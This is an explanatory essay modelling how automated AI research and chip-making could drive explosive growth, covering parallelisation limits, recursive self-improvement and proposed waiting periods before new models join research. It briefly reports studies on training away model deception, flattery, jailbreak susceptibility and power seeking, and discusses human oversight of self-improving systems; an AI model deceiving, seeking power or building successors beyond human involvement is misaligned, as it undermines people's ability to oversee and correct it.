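Increasing returns have a larger effect when the output is more computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu imagine an economy in which AI systems can make chips and chips are the only form of capital. It has K chips and uses a share q of them for training. The others run copies of the model, which make more chips. No chip ever wears out, and the economy reinvests everything it makes. If T is all the training compute used so far, then

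dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × Tᶜ
dT/dt = q × K

With c = 1 and q = 1/2, these become dK/dt = KT/2 and dT/dt = K/2. Dividing one by the other gives dK/dT = T. If K and T both start at 1, it follows that

K = (T² + 1)/2

Substituting this into the equation for T gives dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, which has the solution

T = tan(t/4 + π/4)

The tangent becomes infinite when t/4 + π/4 reaches π/2, so both training compute and the number of chips become infinite at t = π, or about 3.14. The table compares this with the same economy when training brings no improvement (c = 0).

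| Chips, compared with the start | Time with c = 1 | Time taken by the latest doubling | Time with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| 4 times | 1.70 | 0.65 | 2.77 |
| 8 times | 2.13 | 0.43 | 4.16 |
| 16 times | 2.43 | 0.30 | 5.55 |
| 32 times | 2.64 | 0.21 | 6.93 |

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains that a feedback loop accelerates growth only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. With c = 0, chips still help produce more chips, but every doubling takes the same time. With c = 1, the doublings get shorter because each new chip also helps train a model that makes better use of all the others.

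The result shows a tendency and is not a forecast. The number of chips becomes infinite at t = π, but the equations don't determine the unit of time. If the unit is two years, this happens after about six years, and if it is 20 years, after about 63. An infinite number of chips is also impossible, so at least one of the assumptions has to fail before then.

The growth doesn't depend on assuming that chips never wear out. If chips initially wear out exactly as fast as the economy makes them, the number of chips doesn't grow at first. But training continues, so each chip soon produces more than its own replacement, and the number of chips still becomes infinite, at t = 4.4 instead of 3.14. To stop the growth altogether, chips would have to wear out about 2.4 times as fast as the economy first makes them.

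A ceiling on useful training changes the result more. If training brings no further improvement once T reaches 10, growth stops accelerating at t = 2.7. After that, the number of chips grows exponentially at ten times the initial rate and never becomes infinite. In the equations, each new model also gets the full benefit of all earlier training. A developer that trains each new model from scratch loses some of that benefit, so growth would accelerate more slowly.

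### Falling prices and limited demand

Erdil and Besiroglu count units of output and assume stable prices. But a developer pays for its chips with revenue, and quadrupling output may not quadruple revenue. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth requires every dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output.

How far prices fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, selling Q units brings in revenue proportional to

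Q^(1 − 1/ε)

With c = 1, doubling the compute quadruples output, Q. Revenue then doubles only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 2. If ε is 1, revenue does not change.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run price elasticities of demand just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, quadrupling output would raise revenue by only 13%. The estimate compares companies that offer the same open-weight models at different prices, so it includes customers who switch supplier. Total demand probably responds less to price in the short run.

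Much of the extra use that follows a price cut can come from customers switching from other companies' models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the prices of two new models, Terra and Luna, on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. For most of the 19-day programme, Terra cost 60% less than before and Luna 90% less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that customers used 5.6 times as many Terra tokens and 13.8 times as many Luna tokens. At those prices, they would have spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra and 1.4 times as much on Luna. But roughly three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. Their use might also have grown without the discounts, since both models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began.

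A single developer can sell much more by taking customers from its competitors, but if every developer doubles its compute, the industry has to find new uses for the output. The developers would also be bidding against each other for chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so the added chips may cost more than the ones developers already have.

Over longer periods, demand has grown along with output. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in a later version of their paper that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Anthropic's revenue still grew about 14-fold in a year. A short-run elasticity leaves out the demand that develops as businesses find uses for cheap AI, and the demand for work that better models can do but that customers would not have bought from older ones at any price.

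Demand could still run out if few people have money to spend. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could make 10,000 units, but their owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle and output is lower than before automation. The chip-making economy avoids this problem because it reinvests all its output and needs no consumers. In a real economy, owners would keep reinvesting only as long as they expected someone to want what the extra chips could eventually make.

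A large increase in what the copies produce might not show up in the statistics people use to look for explosive growth. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, introducing Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), summarizes Trammell's point that technology could in principle advance many orders of magnitude faster with little change in real GDP growth.

### Tasks and materials that limit output

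The other assumption, that twice as many copies produce twice as much, is reasonable for work such as answering separate customers' questions, but less so when copies have to share one task. In an Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell notes that a factory owner who doubles every input can always do the same thing twice, but a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing.

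Suppose output is proportional to (I × Tᶜ)^λ, where I is the compute used to run copies, T is the compute used to train the model, and λ is below 1. If c = 1, doubling both I and T multiplies output by 4^λ, which is 2.6 at λ = 0.7. Output exactly doubles at λ = 0.5 and less than doubles below that. A fixed supply of electricity, factory space or raw materials can also reduce the gain, because each copy has less to work with as copies are added.

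These losses combine with falling prices. When compute doubles, revenue rises 2.6-fold if λ = 0.7 and prices are stable, or 2.5-fold if output is fully proportional but ε = 3. With both limits, revenue rises only 1.9-fold, so returns are no longer increasing.

Some growth economists expect a stricter limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks that are all essential, so that the scarcest ones, the "weak links", hold back the total. With two tasks, Y₁ and Y₂, a simple version of their formula is

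Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If the output of each task starts at 1, total output is 0.5. Suppose AI does the first task and people do the second. If doubling the compute quadruples Y₁, total output rises to 0.8, an increase of 60%. Even infinite output from the first task would raise total output only to 1.

In this framework, most growth comes from giving machines new tasks, because the weak links soon limit the gains from improving their work on old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses' productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950. Jones and Tonetti call one of their measurements "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated each year.

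They also simulate future growth, which reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, as in the chip-making economy, but not until around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases, but the explosion comes only after machines take over the last weak links. As an example of a weak link, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one.

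Erdil and Besiroglu's chip-making economy has no weak links, because AI systems already do every task in it. The two models therefore describe different periods, and the formula for increasing returns does not give the time the economy takes to get from one to the other. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI's effect on growth to how seriously people take these bottlenecks.

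The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects to an earlier argument by Erdil and Besiroglu for a different reason, which is that research productivity has been falling sharply. This objection is weaker against the 2025 version, in which a developer gets a better model by applying known methods with more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, finds that standard economic models predict a substantial acceleration in growth even without increasing returns, as long as AI can replace human workers at a realistic cost.

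Other economists expect the bottlenecks to ease sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop like the one in the chip-making economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

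## How much does research speed up when many copies do it?

A thousand copies of a model can't do research a thousand times as fast as one copy. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many top researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. The copies all start from the same weights, so many of them will have the same idea or overlook the same mistake. Some steps depend on the results of earlier steps, and someone has to divide up the work, check it and fit the pieces together. The copies also have to wait for their experiments to run.

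### The parallelisation penalty

Economists often describe these losses with a single exponent, λ:

research effort = speed × (number of copies)^λ

Speed here means how fast each copy works compared with a human researcher. The parameter λ describes how much running copies in parallel adds to research. A thousand copies at human speed count as a thousand researchers if λ is 1, but as only one if λ is 0. The loss from a λ below 1 is called the parallelisation penalty.

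If λ is 0.4, running 50 times as many copies multiplies effort by only 50^0.4, or about 4.8. Doubling the effort takes 5.7 times as many copies.

| Increase in the number of copies | Increase in effort, λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 15 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 16 | 7.9 |
| 1 million times | 16,000 | 251 | 63 |

The formula counts speed in full but raises the number of copies to the power of 0.4. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed therefore count as 30 × 30^0.4, or about 117 researchers, instead of 900.

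A developer can therefore sometimes get more research from its chips by running fewer, faster copies, even though this raises the cost per token. The H100 in the earlier serving example could run 62 copies at 42 tokens per second each, or 32 copies at 60. The larger batch produces over a third more text, but with λ at 0.4, the smaller one provides about 10% more research effort. The same is true for any number of such chips.

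Values of λ come from studies of human workers. Copies of a model could do better than people because they can start from the same history of processed text and so need less time to brief one another, but they could also do worse because they are more alike than any two people.

### Thirty copies at thirty times human speed

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about the 900-fold case. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the copies ran on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

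| Researcher | Speedup of one large project | Progress that would normally take longer | Implied overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' in 2; 10 years' in 4 or 5; 30 years' in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' in 0.3; 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
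| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' in 1; 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

The parallelisation penalty alone can't explain such low estimates. Even if 30 copies achieved no more than one copy would, that one copy would still work 30 times as fast as a person, which is more than any of the estimated overall speedups.

Most of the researchers expected the time it takes to run experiments to be the main limit on the speedup. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. If a ten-month project includes four months of waiting for experiments, and the copies do everything else instantly, the project still takes four months, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

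However, more thinking could get more out of each experiment. Copies could watch every run, stop hopeless ones early and catch mistakes before they waste chip time. The researchers' estimates of the gain from eliminating all bugs ranged from 5% to a factor of five. One thought that assigning people and chips to the best projects would speed up a project by a factor of 10 to 100, while another put the gain at 5%.

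Small experiments would gain the most, because writing their code often takes longer than running them. But a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. One researcher's example was training on human ratings, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. Another warned that extra engineers can slow a project down by creating more code for each other to review.

These are informed guesses from five people the interviewers already knew. They date from March 2024, before agents could work alone for hours.

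### Putting the two limits together

A formula can combine the limit from experiments with the parallelisation penalty. Let K be the compute for experiments and L the research labour, each equal to 1 at the start. If both have equal weight, then

pace of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that with ρ = −0.2, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The equal-weight version gives almost the same result, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving (½)^(−5), or 32.

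With the same formula, 900 times as much labour makes research about 10 times as fast, and 117 times as much makes it about 6 times as fast. Both are within the range from the interviews. The parallelisation penalty cuts labour by 87% but the speedup by only about 40%, because with that much labour, research is limited mostly by experiments.

It is uncertain whether ρ is negative. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how compute and labour combine, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour can readily replace compute in their basic model, but not in a second one that accounts for the growing size of leading AI models. The same data therefore support either a strict limit on the speedup or no limit, depending on the model used.

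### What slower researchers would suggest about faster ones

The online essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reverses the question by examining how much an AI company would lose if its researchers were slower and fewer. It compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
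| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | At the median of a leading AI company | A normal mix after rapid hiring | All among the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The argument is that if having that much less labour makes SlowCorp ten times slower than NormalCorp, having a similar amount more should make AutomatedCorp about ten times faster. The essay's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times.

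To allow for the parallelisation penalty, the essay makes the second increase in staff much larger than the first. Going from 800 people to 4,000 at λ = 0.7 multiplies effort by 3.1, and going from 4,000 to 200,000 at λ = 0.3 multiplies it by 3.2. Including the 50-fold difference in speed, each step multiplies effort by about 150 to 160, before counting any difference in quality.

Cutting research effort by some factor can slow progress more than raising it by the same factor speeds it up. With ρ = −0.2, the formula above makes SlowCorp 23 times slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only 7 times faster. Similarly, a farmer would lose most of a wheat crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. The essay's reply to this objection is that the mix of inputs to AI research has already changed enormously. Compute for research grew by more than seven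 orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, so today's balance between people and chips is probably not special.

One reader answered that the scarce input may be experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than compute in general. The number of those experiments did not grow as compute did, because the models grew too. The author suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. That model would be trained with perhaps 1,000 times less compute, a loss equal to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. The reader thought this plausible, but doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2.

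Another reader objected that SlowCorp would do badly partly because AI research has adapted to having many people for each chip. If the industry had always had few people and many chips, it would have automated more of its experiments, and SlowCorp's disadvantage would be smaller. A third reader thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one, since a thousand research groups might keep finding the same 20 insights. The essay assumes that the copies have overcome this lack of diversity, so its estimate leaves out one of the main reasons to expect a large penalty.

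### Agents on OpenAI's research staff

Some AI researchers already manage several copies at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied the use of OpenAI's agent Codex in the week before 11 June 2026. Among users at OpenAI, 28.6% had at least five agents working at once at some point, and 10.7% never had more than one, compared with about two thirds of users outside the company. The median OpenAI employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours a day, and the heaviest users' agents worked far longer.

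AI use at OpenAI grew faster among researchers than in any other department. The median researcher produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 27 times for engineers and 13 times for legal staff.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work by mid-August, up from less than one before June. If each agent counted as one more researcher of equal skill and speed, the workforce would be 4.1 times as large. With λ at 0.4, that would multiply research effort by only about 1.8.

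The effect on research is harder to measure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown. After attendance fell, one team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. The Next Web notes that Johnston and colleagues give no data on whether agents improved the quality of work or reduced the total time it took. OpenAI says agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to rise more slowly than measures such as the amount of code.

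Human attention also limits how many copies are useful. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, so people decided what most agents should work on.

### Research that a program can score

Copies need much less supervision when a program can score their results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem of this kind, which was to find a way to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

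Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They worked separately but shared findings and code through a forum.

The copies did much better when each started with a different research direction. Without one, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers. The parallelisation penalty refers to this kind of repetition, which the researchers could reduce here just by giving the copies different instructions.

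But the best methods depended on the small models and the data the copies had used. When the team tried one of these methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

A second experiment, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on a small model. Each test used one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the results and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

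The team also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to work on seven of these problems. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one problem. On all seven, the copies' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the copies closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

The comparison favored the copies, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the copies' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed random error, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. But much of the gain must be real, because the best methods also worked on a test the copies had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

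The experiment does show that such a search can be cheap. Each copy cost about $4 an hour in inference, so running five copies for 48 hours cost about $960. The team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so the same money would buy less than a working day of one person's time.

The copies again repeated one another. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. But here, giving them different starting ideas from human researchers did not help, and neither did trying a wider range of approaches. This may be because published research on these problems already pointed to a good method, so the copies gained more from refining it than from looking for others.

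Sharing results seemed to matter more. In a test on flattery, the copies closed 23.3% of the gap when they had the forum and 17.1% without it. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set raised the model's score on a test of the ten behaviours to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days would take far longer to test, and extra copies can't shorten a single test.

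### Choosing which ideas to test

When no program can score an idea in advance, someone has to decide which ideas deserve an experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models make this choice. Ten safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

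Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not consistently help the other models.

The more proposals the copies write, the less likely a weak judge is to pick the best one. Suppose copies write 16 proposals and a judge compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, so the best one has to win four times. A judge who is right 60% of the time has a 13% chance of picking it, compared with 35% for one who is right 77% of the time. With 1,024 proposals, the best one has to win ten times, and the chances fall to 0.6% and 7%.

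Asking many copies to vote would cancel their random errors but not errors they share. For example, the models in the test tended to favour whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions said not to focus on this.

The human ratings are also an uncertain standard. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worth doing. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. Both might judge better with more time.

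### Which research tasks multiply well?

Copies help most when a task splits into independent parts and each result is quick to check. Much of the engineering in AI research is like this. For example, a hundred bugs can mostly be fixed separately, and a program can test whether each fix works. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they expected coding, debugging and monitoring training runs to be easier to automate than choosing a research direction or interpreting results.

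Writing one large program is harder to divide among agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines eleven coding agents and finds that seven let one agent direct several others. They mostly use this to explore existing code in parallel, and seldom to write different parts of a program at the same time. Agents writing connected parts have to keep their work compatible, which isn't necessary when they only read separate files. Anthropic has warned that agents are not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time.

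Many copies can also run small experiments in parallel, as long as there are enough chips. Chen and colleagues' copies could test about 150 methods because each test took one chip for half an hour, or about 75 chip-hours in all. Testing 150 designs for a large model, each on 1,000 chips for a week, would take about 25 million chip-hours, or about $50 million at $2 an hour. A developer that can run only five such tests can have a thousand copies compare the designs beforehand, but the gain depends on how well the copies choose the five.

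## What changes when a model helps to build its own successor?

When copies of a model do AI research, some of their discoveries improve the copies. If they find a way to run the current model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and all of them can look for the next improvement. Other discoveries improve training, so the developer gets a better successor from the same chips and puts copies of it to work on the model after that. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Unlike growth through chip-making, it needs no new chips, so it could in principle be much faster.

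### The simplest model

Economists describe the loop with one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the algorithms. It doubles when the same work takes half as much compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises over time.
- E is research effort, the number of researchers (people or copies) at work.
- λ is the exponent for the parallelisation penalty.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

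Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 0, constant effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that effort produces half the growth rate once algorithms are four times as good.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the chips run more copies. The growth rate is then A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

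The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that algorithms are initially improving at a pace that would double their quality in 12 months.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 10.5 months | 12 months | 12.9 months |
| Second doubling | 7.9 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 6.0 months | 12 months | 17.0 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.6 months | 12 months | 19.5 months |
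| Fifth doubling | 3.5 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |

If β is 0.2, A becomes infinite after about 43 months, so the equation must stop holding before then. If β is 0.8, the copies still improve the algorithms that run them, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past growth gives their ratio. If algorithms improved at a steady rate while people did the research, A^(−β) × E^λ must have stayed constant, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. For example, if algorithm quality tripled every year while research inputs doubled, the ratio would be ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6, and the loop would accelerate. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway improvement in AI, often depend on whether this ratio exceeds 1.

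Counting only the number of copies may understate the feedback loop, because better algorithms also get more out of training, which makes each copy of the successor a better researcher. If a tenfold gain in training efficiency also cuts the inference needed by a factor of ten, E grows as A² and progress accelerates whenever 2λ is greater than β. But the developer gets the gain from better training only after training a new model, whereas a faster way to run the current model helps within days.

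### When research also needs experiments

Better algorithms multiply the copies without adding chips for experiments. The formula from the previous section, which combines research labour L with compute for experiments K, can replace E^λ in the loop. With K fixed at 1 and L equal to A^λ,

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × (½ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The result depends on ρ, which describes how well labour and experiments can replace each other. If ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the loop eventually accelerates under the same condition as before, λ > β. If ρ is 0, doubling labour alone always helps, but it counts for only half as much, so the loop accelerates only if λ/2 > β.

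If ρ is negative, the fixed supply of experiments caps research speed. Growth must then eventually slow as ideas get harder to find, unless β is zero or less. A negative β would mean that each discovery made the next one easier, so progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

The next table shows the growth rate compared with its starting value, for λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

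| Improvement in algorithms so far | Labour alone | Labour and experiments, ρ = 0 | Labour and experiments, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 million times | 251 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

In the last column, the loop speeds up to a peak about a third above its starting rate, then fades. A small change in ρ therefore makes the difference between runaway growth and a modest boost. The available data on AI companies' spending are consistent with either a positive or a negative ρ.

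Two things could loosen the limit. Developers keep buying chips, which raises K, although progress would then depend on how fast they can buy them. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, but this helps only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size instead of needing larger ones for every new generation.

### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

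Both versions assume that more researchers always bring faster progress, even if each one adds less than the last. Trammell objected to this assumption in July 2026. In his example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because somebody has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

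Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. The tools available at any moment limit how many researchers can be useful. Extra copies help as in the standard model up to that limit, but any beyond it add nothing until the tools improve.

Three outcomes are possible once AI does all the research. If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than research gets harder, the explosion happens later and more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to keep growth exponential, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

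Suppose the maximum number of useful researchers grows as A^p. While that maximum limits research, the growth rate is proportional to A^(pλ−β). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.2, a tenfold improvement in algorithms makes growth 2.5 times as fast if p is 1, but only 1.26 times as fast if p is 0.5. If p is 1/3, growth doesn't accelerate. Comparing past growth rates gives only λ/β, so it can't determine p. Trammell thinks research tools have usually kept up with the number of researchers, but that number has never grown as fast as the number of copies might.

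Trammell gives two main reasons to expect a ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments take time, because each step of a training run needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only a technical advance such as faster chips makes a single run shorter. A developer also can't avoid these sequential steps by trying every possible model at once. Even with one bit per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

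The second is coordination. A million copies are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Trammell expects automation to greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work together, because copies are much easier to brief than people. But that increase would happen only once, while the number of copies could keep growing.

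Coordination is also harder because the copies are alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may be able to fix this, since neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so a future team of AI researchers could be more varied than a human one. Copies could also get better at choosing research directions much faster than people do, which would speed up research without adding more copies.

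The size of the ceiling is an empirical question that few people have studied. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT (a small, open-source language model) more efficient, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group starts from the same point, the test would distinguish the loss caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. It would also show how large a group can get before agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that limit. The history of NanoGPT could provide further evidence, because researchers could have found independent improvements in parallel but probably had to find those that build on one another in order.

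### The wait before a new model joins the research

The interval between generations also limits the loop, since a better model can't speed up research until researchers start using it. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would lengthen this interval by making AI companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The law is meant to keep companies from reaching the point where models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei considers dangerous and possible in the near future. The proposal places this at the far end of a range of self-improvement that starts with things AI companies have done for years, such as using models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code for filtering data. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures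 Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes the proposal and estimates its effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

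A wait costs less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, the developer gets 90 days' worth of unaided research instead of 120. At the new model's pace, it makes up the missing 30 in 15 days. In general,

delay per generation = length of wait × (1 − old pace ÷ new pace)

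If eight generations each bring the same proportional gain, the total delay is 120 days with a 60-day wait and 28 days with a 14-day wait. The formula holds as long as each generation lasts longer than the wait. If a developer trained a much better model every month, a 60-day rule would keep its researchers two models behind, so the rule slows the loop more as the loop gets faster. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

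The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress is far more detailed, but it also predicts delays of months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. They give the same explanation for the small delay, which is that the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

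| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two sets of estimates are not independent, so their agreement adds little confidence.

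Amodei has argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not gain that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström is blunter about Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits would then add at most 84 days, and less in practice because some research would continue during each wait.

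### Why a six-week training delay may cost only days

Anthropic postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, but this may have even less effect. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing the delay with the American lead over Chinese models, which is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

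The difference arises because Anthropic's researchers and their agents keep improving algorithms during the pre-training delay, and chips that would have been busy with pre-training can run experiments instead. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found by then, so the model should be somewhat better than one started in November. If the estimate is right, the continuing research makes up for about 39 or 40 of the 42 days. The pre-training delay also happens only once, while the 14-day wait would apply to every new frontier model, so Lifland expects the shorter wait to have the larger effect over time.

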